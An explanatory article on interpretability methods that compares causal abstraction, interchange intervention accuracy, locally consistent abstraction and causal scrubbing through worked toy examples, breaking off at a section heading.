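# Strict and permissive tests of explanations in neural network interpretability

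## Explanations of a network as graphs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain, in steps a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers, then applies many layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the multipliers, so no programmer writes the steps the network follows. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and anyone with a copy of the network can read or overwrite any of them.

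Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a network is a closed, deterministic system, so one can account for any output by going through the arithmetic. But that account doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network is fair or safe to deploy. They want a short explanation of what the parts do, for example that two parts each check a different thing and a later part combines the results. Such explanations are easy to invent, and a wrong one can match the network's outputs perfectly. Researchers have therefore built tests for them, but the tests sometimes give conflicting results. Comparing the tests requires an exact definition of an explanation.

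### The network graph

A computational graph consists of nodes with arrows between them. Each node computes one value, and the arrows into it show which values it depends on. The arrows never form a loop, so the nodes can compute their values in order from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The network written as a computational graph is called the network graph, or L.

Several choices of L can be correct for the same network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the usual nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position on its own. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. An attention head in the first layer therefore has an arrow to components in every later layer. *Towards Automated Circuit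 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the level of detail as the researcher's choice. The nodes can be whole heads or single neurons, and a component can also have a separate node for each position in the text. This choice greatly affects the size of L. The paper's graph of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 32,000 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each node a separate copy at every position, which results in about 590,000 edges for the same model on one task and over 25 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

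*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows still more freedom. The graph can be rewritten in any way that gives the same result on every input in the dataset, for example by splitting a sum into terms or combining components. The post reduces the graph of one small transformer to five nodes. The choice of graph matters because an explanation can only refer to nodes in the graph. If one node contains two features, an explanation can't make a claim about just one of them until the node is split.

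### The explanation and its node map

An explanation is a second, smaller graph, H, whose nodes are steps a person understands. It comes with a node map, Π, which maps each node of H to the node of L it describes.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy case. The input is three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, plus a label that gives the correct answer, True or False. In L, nodes A, B and C each take in the numbers, a further node R takes in A, B and C, and a loss function compares R with the label. The explanation H has three steps:

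- A′ checks whether z1 > 3.
- B′ checks whether z2 > 3.
- R′ is True if A′ or B′ is True.

The node map is the obvious one: Π(A′) = A, Π(B′) = B, Π(R′) = R.

Anyone who proposes this pair (H, Π) is making a claim about the network's internal computation as well as its outputs. The activation at A must encode whether z1 is above 3, the activation at B must encode the same for z2, and R must combine the two answers. Nothing else may affect the behaviour. Node C has no counterpart in H, so its activation should make no difference, and neither should the third number or anything A receives from the second.

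Redwood Research requires the map Π to send different nodes of the explanation H to different nodes of the network L, and each arrow in H to have a matching arrow in L. In the looser Stanford framework, one node of H can stand for a group of neurons. In a worked example from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the step "are the first two shapes equal?" corresponds to a group of four neurons.

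The activation at A may be a vector of several hundred numbers, and the node map Π does not specify which vectors mean True. A value map, τ, is a function that translates activations into values of H. Only some tests require one.

### Why an explanation holds only on a distribution

An explanation always comes with an input distribution, D, the inputs on which it should hold. Part of the reason is practical, since researchers usually pick one clearly defined behaviour and collect prompts that bring it out. For example, GPT-2 Small continues prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, and the explanation only has to cover how it does that. Researchers had explained the behaviour of a few small models on the full training distribution, but in 2023 Conmy and colleagues called this intractable for language models.

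The other reason is that the meaning of the explanation depends partly on D. If D contains only whole numbers, "z1 is above 3" and "z1 is at least 4" are the same step, and only an input such as 3.5, which is not in D, could distinguish them. Similarly, if z1 and z2 are equal in every input in D, no experiment with those inputs can reveal whether A checks the first number or the second. Redwood Research lists this as a limit of its own method, which cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

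A network can have different explanations on different distributions even when its mechanism is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed (copy a token that appeared earlier in the sequence) and varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. From five Pythia language models they extracted 75 circuits, subgraphs that recover most of the model's performance on the task. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but they worked on each other's inputs, and a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. The search therefore seems to have picked different edges for the same computation. The circuits do not distinguish token positions, so the analysis could have missed a difference at that finer level.

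### Interchange interventions

Comparing outputs on ordinary runs is a weak check. In the toy case, we could keep the three steps of H but swap two entries of the node map, so that A′ describes node B and B′ describes node A. H would still give the right answer on every input, even though the claims about the inside of the network would be wrong.

An interchange intervention can expose the error. One runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activation at some node with the value that node takes on a different input, the source. Everything downstream then runs as usual. One does the same to the matching node of H and compares. (Redwood Research's name for the replacement in L is resampling ablation.)

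The first pair of inputs comes from Redwood Research, with base (5, 6, 7, True) and source (8, 0, 4, True). The target is node A. Since 5 and 8 are both above 3, A′ is True on both inputs, so under the correct explanation the swap should not change the output.

A third input makes the test harder to pass. Let the base be (8, 0, 4, True) and the source (2, 9, 1, True), and replace A again. In H, A′ changes from True to False because 2 is not above 3, and B′ stays False because 0 is not above 3, so R′ becomes False. If the network works the way H describes, its answer must also change to False, even though the correct answer for both inputs is True.

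The same experiment can be run on the explanation with the swapped node map. Setting A′ to its source value still makes R′ False. But the matching node in the network is now B, and B's activation on the source means "9 is above 3". The network then has True at both A and B, so it outputs True. The two graphs give different outputs, which shows that the node map is wrong.

Some projects replace a node's activation with zero, and others use its average over the dataset. Redwood Research objects that both can push the network into states it never reaches by itself, so a drop in performance may come from the odd state and not from the missing information. An activation from another input is at least one the node really produces, but A and B may then hold values that no single input would give them together.

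The vocabulary of interventions comes from the study of causality and applies directly to neural networks. Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism that computes its value from the others. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution. Such a model is a computational graph in which the variables are nodes and the mechanisms are node functions, and solving the equations is a forward pass. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, as overwriting an activation does. Unlike in medicine or economics, there is no noise to average out and no hidden variable to account for, and the only randomness comes from drawing inputs from D.

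### Where the tests came from and what they are for

Philosophers and computer scientists had asked when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one before anybody applied the question to neural networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned that theory into a procedure in which researchers write down a candidate H, search for a node map, and check it with interchange interventions. Their simplest illustration is a network that adds three numbers. If some location holds the sum of the first two, then running the network on (1, 2, 3) while replacing that location's activation with the one from (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This line of work produced full causal abstraction, which compares every node of H after every intervention, and the interchange test, which compares only the outputs.

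In 2022, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations in every way an explanation permits and then measures whether the network's average behaviour stays the same. Locally consistent abstraction compares H and L one step at a time. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, developed it while working on a broader project about simplifying computations of any kind.

These can all serve the same purposes, most directly to check a hypothesis somebody already has. Redwood Research hoped causal scrubbing would be a mechanical check that did not depend on each researcher's judgment. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad, and that this helped persuade the team to leave interpretability. A reply to his review mentions toy networks for modular arithmetic where the explanations held up well.

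A computer can also search for explanations. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues starts at the output and works backwards, removing each edge whose replacement with an activation from another prompt barely changes the result. On the task with the years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The algorithm returns only part of L, however, and a person still has to work out what each node does.

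Or one can fix H and change the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check on paper. A network should output True only if both of its inputs are True. With 1 for True and 0 for False, its two hidden units compute

- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

and it answers True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The explanation they want it to fit has h1 standing for the first input and h2 for the second. Run the network on (False, True), where h2 is 0.50, and put in h1 from (True, False), which is 0.45. Under the explanation both inputs now count as True, so the answer should be True, but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers False. Of the 32 possible swaps of a single unit, 6 fail in this way. A single training update on such a swap adjusted the weights enough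 that all 32 came out right, and the network still handled the ordinary inputs correctly.

The last use, mechanistic anomaly detection, does not require a human to read the explanation. One fits an explanation to a model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then checks whether it holds on a new input. If it does not, the model may have produced its output by a different mechanism, and the input should be flagged. Much of Redwood Research's interest in causal scrubbing came from applications in which software handles the explanations and nobody has to understand them.

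### When one test is stricter than another

A test takes L, D and an explanation (H, Π), and either accepts or rejects the explanation. Test S is stricter than test T if T accepts every explanation that S accepts, whatever the network and distribution, and in at least one case also accepts an explanation that S rejects.

For many pairs of tests, each accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Two crude tests on the toy case show this. Suppose the network works as Redwood Research's explanation describes, with A and B carrying only the answers to their own checks. The output check accepts H if it gives the same answers as the network on ordinary runs. The node check ignores the output and accepts H if the activations that Π assigns to A′ and B′ determine their values.

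| Explanation | Output check | Node check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct node map | accepts | accepts |
| Correct steps, A and B swapped in the node map | accepts | rejects |
| Correct node map, but R′ uses AND in place of OR | rejects | accepts |

The AND version fails the output check on (8, 0, 4, True), where only one of the two conditions holds. It passes the node check because its claims about A and B are true. The sets of accepted explanations overlap in the top row, but each test also accepts an explanation that the other rejects, so the two tests are incomparable. A test that accepts two explanations is stricter than one that accepts two thousand only if both of the two are among the two thousand.

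Requiring an explanation to pass both checks gives a test that is stricter than either. Only the correct explanation passes it here, but that result is particular to this example. A stricter test is not always better. The strictest possible test is useless because it rejects every explanation, including the correct one.

The definition also assumes that each test gives a pass or a fail, but experiments on real networks produce scores, so researchers must choose a pass mark. One test can be stricter than another when passing requires a perfect score, yet may no longer be stricter when each test has its own pass mark of, say, 90%. Even when passing requires a perfect score, full causal abstraction, the interchange test, locally consistent abstraction and causal scrubbing form only a partial order, in which one test is stricter in some pairs and neither is in others.

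## Causal abstraction and the two weaker tests derived from it

Full causal abstraction requires an explanation to match the network at every node of H, whatever values are written into the activations. This is rarely feasible to check on a real model. The interchange test and locally consistent abstraction each drop a different part of the requirement to make the test practical to run.

### The full condition

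Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, state the condition for deterministic graphs. Each node X of H has its own value map, defined for any activation of Π(X), and τ applies all of these maps at once. An intervention i sets some nodes of L to chosen values. The matching intervention on H, τ(i), sets X to the image of v under X's value map wherever i sets Π(X) to v. If i also sets a node with no counterpart in H, τ(i) omits that change.

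Let L(x; i) stand for the values of all nodes of L on input x under intervention i, and H(x; i) for the same in H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every x and every i,

τ(L(x; i)) = H(x; τ(i)).

The map τ must not change the value of the output node. Otherwise, τ could map every output to the same value, leaving nothing to explain.

Papers usually draw this equation as a square, with an intervention on L in one corner and a complete set of values for H in the opposite corner. One route between them is to run L under the intervention and then translate the resulting activations; the other is to translate the intervention and then run H under it. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always end at the same values.

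We can try this on Redwood Research's toy case by giving the nodes some arithmetic. Let A = z1 − 3, B = z2 − 3 and C = z3, and let R be True when the larger of A and B is above 0. The value maps for A and B translate positive numbers as True and all others as False. Suppose we run the network on (8, 0, 4) and overwrite A with −1.

- Run, then translate: A is −1, B is −3 and R is False, so A′, B′ and R′ should all be False.
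- Translate, then run: −1 becomes False, so A′ is False. B′ is False because 0 is not above 3, and R′ is therefore False.

The routes agree at every node, and they would for any numbers in A and B, because the larger of two numbers is positive exactly when at least one of them is. Overwriting C changes nothing in either graph.

The condition comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* by Beckers and Halpern (2019). They found the existing notion, exact transformation, too loose because it let one choose freely which intervention on the coarse model corresponds to which intervention on the detailed one. They required the value map to determine this correspondence, and then added further restrictions. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters and makes each coarse variable depend on one cluster.

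Lorenz and Tull (2026) retell one of the examples in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. A campaign picks its advertisements, then 99 people vote on a petition, which passes if more than 49 say yes. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each. It still gives the right result if somebody forces 20 people in one group to vote yes and the other 13 to vote no, because it doesn't matter which 20 they are. Jenner and colleagues' condition is constructive abstraction with no randomness and only one node of L for each node of H.

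### Why researchers rarely check it directly

The value maps in the toy case took one line to write. In a trained network, a researcher who suspects that an activation encodes "z1 is above 3" usually has no formula for how it does so. Often the researcher only wants to test whether the activation contains that information in some form.

The other difficulty is that "every intervention" includes setting activations to values that no input produces. Suppose the inputs in the toy case are digits from 0 to 9, so that A always lies between −3 and 6, and the network is altered so that R is also False whenever A is 50 or more. The network behaves as before on all thousand inputs, and swapping activations between inputs doesn't reveal the change. But if A is set to 100 on the input (5, 6, 7), the network outputs False. H outputs True whatever value 100 is translated to, because B′ is True. No value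 map can make the two agree, and full causal abstraction rejects the explanation because of a state the network never enters without intervention.

It's debatable whether that counts against the explanation. In their 2025 journal paper, Geiger and colleagues allow value maps to be partial, so an activation that no input produces can go without a translation, and interventions that use it don't count. Beckers and Halpern had required a translation for every value. The journal paper also skips interventions on nodes such as C that have no counterpart in H, whereas Jenner and colleagues include them. "Causal abstraction" therefore refers to several conditions of slightly different strictness, and a claim that an explanation satisfies it should specify the set of interventions.

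Lorenz and Tull call one of these variants interchange abstraction. It is constructive abstraction restricted to activations that inputs produce, though different nodes may take their activations from different inputs. It still compares every node of H, and the altered network with the cut-off at 50 passes it.

Restricting the activations makes the number of interventions finite, but it can still be large. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that takes four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon, and checks whether the shapes are equal within both the first pair and the second or within neither. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, and H has two intermediate steps, one for each pair. Checking one step means combining every base with every source, which takes 81² = 6,561 interventions. Overwriting both steps, each from its own source, takes 81³ = 531,441. A computer can run all of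 these easily, and the paper's accompanying notebook does so. With 10,000 prompts and five steps, however, overwriting all five would take 10²⁴ interventions.

### The interchange test

An interchange intervention can overwrite several steps of H at once, each with the value from its own source input. L and H take their replacement values from the same inputs, so the two interventions match without an explicit specification of how values in L map to values in H.

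As Geiger and colleagues explain, this amounts to an implicit value map that translates the activation a source produces into the value H has on that source. If no such map exists, the causal abstraction fails. For example, if A held z1 capped at 3, the inputs 3 and 5 would produce the same activation, but A′ is False for 3 and True for 5.

Using the same inputs settles how to intervene, but not how to compare the results. After a swap, the nodes further down may hold activations that no input has produced, and the implicit map has no translation for them. The interchange test therefore compares only the outputs, which need no translation. Geiger and colleagues introduced the score that goes with it, interchange intervention accuracy, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*:

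IIA = the probability, over random bases and sources, that L and H give the same output after the matching swaps.

If all sources are identical to the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is how often L and H give the same output. The small network for "both inputs are True" from the previous section has an IIA of 81.25% because 6 of 32 swaps failed, even though all its answers are right without swaps.

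Every explanation that satisfies full causal abstraction passes this test. If the condition holds without any intervention, the activation on a source translates to H's value on that source, so the two halves of a swap are i and τ(i). The condition then requires all nodes to match, including the output. The reverse doesn't hold, because the interchange test doesn't check the intermediate nodes.

An IIA score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the toy case with digits as inputs, all equally likely, an explanation can get an IIA of 73% even if its node map is entirely wrong, with A′ describing B and B′ describing A. Overwriting A′ from a random source makes the answer in H depend on the source's first number and the base's second, and the answer in L depend on the base's first number and the source's second. The two answers are therefore independent, but each is True 84% of the time,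 so they agree by chance 73% of the time.

Counting only the swaps that change H's answer lowers the figure to 30%. Geiger and colleagues took a similar precaution in their first study of 2021 by concentrating on pairs of examples where the intervention changes the output. A later paper that reports IIA over all random pairs may therefore show higher numbers for an explanation that is no better.

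Trained models that perform a task similarly well can still differ in IIA. In *Inducing Causal Structure*, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to label the logical relation between two sentences. Training it on extra examples built by recombining phrases gave consistently excellent accuracy but very low IIA. Training it directly on swaps brought both figures close to 100%, provided that the single intermediate step of H was assigned to layer 6 or later.

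IIA is also an average by choice. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead relaxes the exact condition by measuring the largest error over all interventions on the detailed model. One bad intervention in a million can determine that maximum but has almost no effect on IIA. The worst case seems more relevant for a network that might contain a rarely used mechanism, but random swaps can't be relied on to find it. Even 10,000 swaps without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

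### What an IIA of 100% establishes

A real result links perfect performance on swaps to causal abstraction, but it covers less than some papers suggest. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that an explanation with an IIA of 100% exactly abstracts the network, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) treats zero loss on swaps as a guarantee of causal abstraction.

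The result comes from Geiger and colleagues. Their training loss sums a nonnegative penalty over every pair of base and source, so if the total is zero, each penalty is zero and the outputs agree on every pair. This agreement is their paper's condition for causal abstraction, but applied to a reduced explanation that keeps one intermediate step of H and marginalises out the rest. Marginalising out a step means deleting it and using its inputs to compute directly whatever depended on it.

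When only one step is left, nothing lies between a swap and the output, so comparing outputs checks every effect the swap can have. But if the output never depended on that step, the outputs would agree after every swap, whatever the activation contained. A value map for the step is certain to exist only if any two of the step's values lead to different outputs on at least one base.

Jenner and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to explanations with several intermediate steps. It can fail, for example, for a small network that should output True if z1 and z2 are both above 3.

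- Node P checks whether z1 > 3.
- Node Q copies P if z2 is above 3. Otherwise it ignores P and checks z1 again.
- The output is True if Q is True and z2 > 3.

The explanation H is simpler. P′ checks whether z1 > 3, Q′ copies P′, and the output is computed as in the network. Suppose we run both graphs on (5, 1) and overwrite P and P′ with their values from (2, 9). In H, P′ and Q′ are both False. In the network, P is also False, but Q is True because z2 is only 1, and in that case Q is computed directly from z1. The output is False in both graphs because it can be True only when z2 is above 3.

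The same thing happens on every base where Q ignores P: the output is False anyway, so the error doesn't show. Where z2 is above 3, Q does copy P. IIA is therefore 100% over all possible swaps, including swaps of both steps at once, even though the claim that Q′ copies P′ is wrong. An explanation that keeps only P′, or only Q′, is a causal abstraction, because the mistake is in how the two steps connect and marginalising out either step removes it.

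So a perfect IIA justifies a statement about one step at a time. For an explanation with several steps, it shows that the outputs respond correctly to swaps. That may be all somebody needs if they only plan to edit activations and watch the output. It is not enough for a claim about the route by which the network gets there. (Early papers also swapped only one step at a time, which Jenner and colleagues show to be weaker still.)

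### Locally consistent abstraction

Jenner arrived at locally consistent abstraction (LCA) from computer science. His *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations* (2023) defines abstractions without using causes or interventions. It describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function that carries out one step. For a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, the memory state is the tape and the machine's internal register. An abstraction is a function that throws away part of the state. It is consistent if taking a step and then throwing information away gives the same result as throwing the information away first and then taking a step in the abstraction.

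Jenner also notes that two useless abstractions meet the condition perfectly. One keeps the entire computation, and the other discards everything, leaving a single abstract state. He therefore also wanted an abstraction to be small and to help predict the output. On graphs, the rule that τ leaves outputs unchanged excludes the single-state abstraction unless the output is constant. A complete copy of L still passes both LCA and full causal abstraction, because neither measures simplicity.

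For a graph, a step is the calculation of one node from its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Let f_X be the function that computes X in H, and f_Π(X) the one that computes the matching node in L. The explanation is locally consistent if, at every node X,

f_X ∘ τ = τ ∘ f_Π(X).

The left side translates the parents' activations and then computes the step in H. The right side computes the step in L and then translates the result. Parents without a counterpart in H drop out during translation. For node R of the toy case, with A = 2, B = −3 and C = 4, translating first gives "True or False", which is True. Computing first also gives True, because 2 is above 0.

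LCA thus compares intermediate nodes, which the interchange test cannot do, but it needs the value maps to do so. A program can search for these maps, so researchers don't have to supply them. Jenner and colleagues fix the value map on the output and accept an explanation if any choice of the other maps makes it consistent. How permissive this makes the test is a serious, separate question.

Finding the value maps can also be hard. If an activation is an encrypted form of the input and the matching step of H is the input itself, both graphs take little compute to run, but finding the value map requires breaking the encryption. Jenner and colleagues expect the overhead to be reasonably small when simple linear maps suffice and H is much smaller than the network. Once the maps are found, a check takes time proportional to the size of the graphs.

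In practice one can't test the equation on all possible activations, so it matters where the parents' activations come from. Jenner and colleagues describe two options:

- **One shared input:** draw one input from D and compute all the parents from it.
- **One input per parent:** draw a separate input for each parent, so that they can hold values that never occur together on an ordinary run.

The network with P and Q shows the difference. Q has three parents, P, z1 and z2. If all three come from the same input, P always equals the result of checking z1, so Q has the same value whether it copies P or repeats the check, and LCA accepts the explanation. If each parent has its own input, P can be False while z1 is 5 and z2 is 1. Q is then True although Q′ is False. With random digits this happens in about 19% of draws, so LCA soon rejects an explanation that gets a perfect score on the interchange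 test.

Separate inputs are not necessarily better, because they break up combinations that always occur together in D, and a network may depend on those combinations. An explanation meant only for ordinary runs can then fail on a state that no ordinary run contains. A compromise is to draw the parents that H mentions from different inputs and all the others from a single input.

### From single steps to the whole graph

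If local consistency holds exactly for every value the parents could take, it implies full causal abstraction. L and H start from the same input. Suppose that all parents of a node X already match under an intervention. If the intervention overwrites X, then X matches because τ(i) sets it to the translation of the new value. If not, local consistency ensures that X matches because its parents do. Repeating this argument for each node in the order of computation shows that every node matches, including the output.

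Full causal abstraction also implies LCA, because overwriting all of a node's parents and then looking at that node checks a single step. The two are therefore the same condition when tested on all values. They differ in practice only because a real check has to use samples.

The argument holds only if each step works on whatever the previous step passes on. After an intervention, that may be something D never produces. Suppose two nodes, M and N, are each 1 if z1 > 3 and 0 otherwise. Node S is their sum, and the output is True if S is 2. In the explanation H, S′ is True if M′ or N′ is True, and the output copies S′. The value map for S translates 0 as False, and both 1 and 2 as True.

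LCA accepts this, even with a separate input for each parent. At S, the pair (1, 0) gives a sum of 1, which translates as True, and "True or False" is also True. At the output, the samples of S come from ordinary runs, where M and N are always equal, so the sum is 0 or 2, and the check passes for both values. The check at S can produce a sum of 1, but LCA only translates that 1 and never passes it on to the output.

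The interchange test does pass it on. If we run the network on an input with z1 = 5 and overwrite M with its value from an input with z1 = 2, the sum is 1 and the network answers False. In H, N′ is still True, so the answer is True. The network needs both checks to succeed, while the explanation requires only one, but ordinary runs don't reveal this difference because the checks never disagree. Anyone who intends to overwrite activations needs an explanation that gets this right, but it makes no difference for predicting the network's answers on D.

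The equivalence on all values also depends on Jenner and colleagues' simple setting, where each step of H has one node in L and each arrow in H has a matching arrow in L. When a step stands for a group of neurons and H omits the layers before it, we must first specify which part of L carries out the step. Lorenz and Tull prove when this is possible for deterministic models such as neural networks. A constructive abstraction also holds step by step if nodes assigned to other steps can reach the nodes of a step X only through those assigned to X's parents. Lorenz and Tull note that the definition in Englberger and Dhami's *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), after a repair, amounts to this step-by-step kind.

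Early attention heads in a transformer have direct arrows to all later layers. So an explanation in which such a head affects the output only through a middle component would break the rule, even if nothing relevant travels along the direct arrow. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the causal abstractions people find interesting in practice satisfy the rule.

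## Causal scrubbing and how the four tests rank

In causal scrubbing, the researcher uses H only to work out which of the network's activations should be interchangeable, swaps as many of them as possible within one run, and checks how well the network still does its job. This requires no value maps and no interventions on H. The test doesn't compare the network's output with H's, so the two can be of different kinds. The network graph usually ends in a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, even if every step of H is just True or False.

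### The algorithm

An explanation H implies that two kinds of swap are harmless. If two inputs give a step of H the same value, the matching node's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. Any part of the network that H leaves out should work equally well with its activation from any other input. Redwood Research make every swap that the explanation doesn't rule out, all in the same run.

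The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from D and assign it to the output node.
2. Take a node with an assigned input and look at its parents in L. Some of them match parents in H, and these are the important ones. For each, draw a new input at random from those in D that give the matching step of H the same value as the assigned input does, and assign it to that parent.
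3. Draw one more input without any restriction and use it for all the node's other parents. Their activations come from an ordinary run on that input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important parent until only input nodes remain.
5. Compute the important nodes in order, from the inputs to the output.

The researcher does this for many reference inputs and compares the average result with the network's ordinary average.

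Step 3 uses a single input because the result would otherwise depend on how the graph is divided into nodes. If each node got its own random input, an attention layer treated as one node would get one, while the same layer split into twelve heads would get twelve. In an appendix, Redwood Research also accepts separate inputs as reasonable, but using them tests a more specific explanation because it permits strictly more swaps.

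Most circuit researchers only ask which paths through a network matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that causal scrubbing replaces activations inside the proposed circuit as well as outside it. To replace those inside, the researcher has to state what information each node carries.

### One run on the toy case

Redwood Research's toy case is small enough to scrub by hand. As before, z1, z2 and z3 are digits, all equally likely, with A = z1 − 3, B = z2 − 3 and C = z3. R is True if the larger of A and B is above 0. The loss is 0 if R agrees with the label and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True).

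- At the loss, the label matters, so it stays True. R′ is True on the reference, so R can have any of the 840 inputs (out of 1,000) that make R′ True. Say we draw (8, 0, 4).
- At R, the assigned input (8, 0, 4) makes A′ True and B′ False. A gets an input whose first number is above 3, say (6, 2, 9). B gets one whose second number is at most 3, say (1, 3, 5). C has no counterpart in H and gets any input, say (2, 9, 1).
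- At A, only the first number matters. A keeps the 6 and takes its other two numbers from a further random input, say 7 and 3.
- At B, only the second number matters. B keeps the 3 and takes 9 and 0 from yet another input.

Now we compute forwards. A is 6 − 3 = 3, B is 3 − 3 = 0 and C is 1, so R is True. This matches the label, so the loss is still 0, although the calculation used none of the numbers 5, 6 and 7.

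B′ was True on the reference input, but B now holds a value that means False. Jenner and colleagues summarise scrubbing as allowing only interventions that leave H unchanged. In the published pseudocode, each swap leaves H unchanged at the node where it happens. Swapping the input at R preserved R′ but changed B′.

If the node map is wrong, with A′ describing B and B′ describing A, the same procedure randomizes the number that each node depends on. The researcher keeps the first number when computing B and draws the second at random, but B depends only on the second. A likewise gets a random first number. R is then unrelated to the label and matches it 73% of the time by chance. The IIA of this explanation is also 73%.

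Redwood Research report a score that corrects for chance:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss on randomly permuted labels. In the toy case, it is 27%, the same as the scrubbed loss under the wrong node map, so that explanation recovers 0%, while the correct one recovers 100%. Redwood Research warns against reading the score as a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%.

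Causal scrubbing compares averages because matching every output would require researchers to explain noise, including the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network. But averaging allows errors to cancel. A scrubbed network gets a perfect score if it fails on some inputs the original got right and succeeds on equally many that the original got wrong.

Scrubbing also depends on D containing suitable inputs. If a step of H records a name that appears at three exact positions in a text, probably no other text in the dataset has the same value, so there is nothing to swap and the step goes untested. Continuous quantities cause the same problem because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. One workaround is to rewrite the activation as a predicted value plus an error, then declare the error unimportant. Scrubbing can then swap the error freely, and performance drops if the prediction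 missed something the network uses.

### Treeification

The algorithm visits a node once for each path from that node to the output, and draws new inputs each time. This has the same effect as treeification, which means copying nodes until the graph becomes a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a four-node graph (its letters are unrelated to those in the toy case). A is the input and D the output. B takes in A, C takes in A and B, and D takes in B and C. The three paths from A to D are A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D.

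To see the difference, let B copy A, let C be A + B, and let D be B + C. An input of 10 then gives D = 10 + 20 = 30. On the original graph, we can overwrite B, C or both with activations from other inputs. If we take B from input 1 and C from input 10, D is 1 + 20 = 21. If we overwrite only B, its new value reaches D both directly and through C. Whichever nodes we overwrite, D is one input plus twice another, so it mixes at most two inputs.

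The tree has two copies of B, one feeding D and one feeding C. If the copy that feeds D receives 1, the copy that feeds C receives 10, and the A that feeds C directly receives 100, then C is 110 and D is 111. No swap on the original graph can produce 111 from the inputs 1, 10 and 100.

A network can be wrong in such a state. Suppose B and C stay the same, but D now reports whether B + C is odd, and the only inputs are 1, 10 and 100, all equally likely. B + C is three times the input, so the network correctly reports whether the input is odd. The explanation H has the same arrows but tracks only whether the value at each step is odd or even. Now suppose we change the network so that it gives the wrong answer when B is 1 and C is 110.

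The explanation still gets an IIA of 100% on the interchange test, because the test's swaps never produce that pair. It also passes LCA, whether the parents share an input or each have their own. Scrubbing can produce the pair when the reference is 1. The copy of B that feeds D must then hold 1, the only odd input. C′ is even on every input, so C can be computed from any of the three inputs, and one draw in three gives C = 110. The network therefore fails in a ninth of all scrubbed runs, and the loss recovered is 75%.

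### Which correlations survive

Causal scrubbing swaps everything that can be swapped, but the values coming into each node of H have the same joint distribution in scrubbed runs as in ordinary runs. Redwood Research prove this in their appendix. For example, A′ and B′ are both True on 36% of digit inputs, so the two activations that reach R both represent True in 36% of scrubbed runs.

This is because the input assigned to any node is always distributed like D. The reference input comes from D, and replacing it with a random input that has the same value of R′ doesn't change the overall distribution. Each later replacement also preserves this distribution.

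Many distributions over the tree's inputs would satisfy this rule. Redwood Research's theorem states that scrubbing yields the one with maximum entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. If the number of possible inputs is finite, there is only one such distribution. Once a node's value in H is fixed, scrubbing draws the inputs behind it independently of everything else in the tree, so the only correlations left are those that the rule demands. (The proof applies to a treeified H with extra dummy nodes for the unimportant parts of L.)

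The appendix also shows that this entropy equals the entropy of H's output plus the information that each step of H discards. A step that reduces a digit to "above 3 or not" discards a lot and so allows many swaps in the network, while a step that passes on everything it receives allows none.

The rule explains why scrubbing can be lenient. In the previous section's network, M and N make the same check and both must succeed, while H requires only one success. M′ and N′ feed the same step of H and always agree on ordinary runs, so scrubbing keeps them in agreement. It never combines a success at M with a failure at N, so it accepts the explanation that the interchange test rejects.

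Jenny Nitishinskaya, who co-authored causal scrubbing, considers the rule an important part of the method because it determines which interventions to make as well as how to make them. The interchange test leaves the researcher to decide which nodes to overwrite together and how to pick the sources.

### The cost of a run

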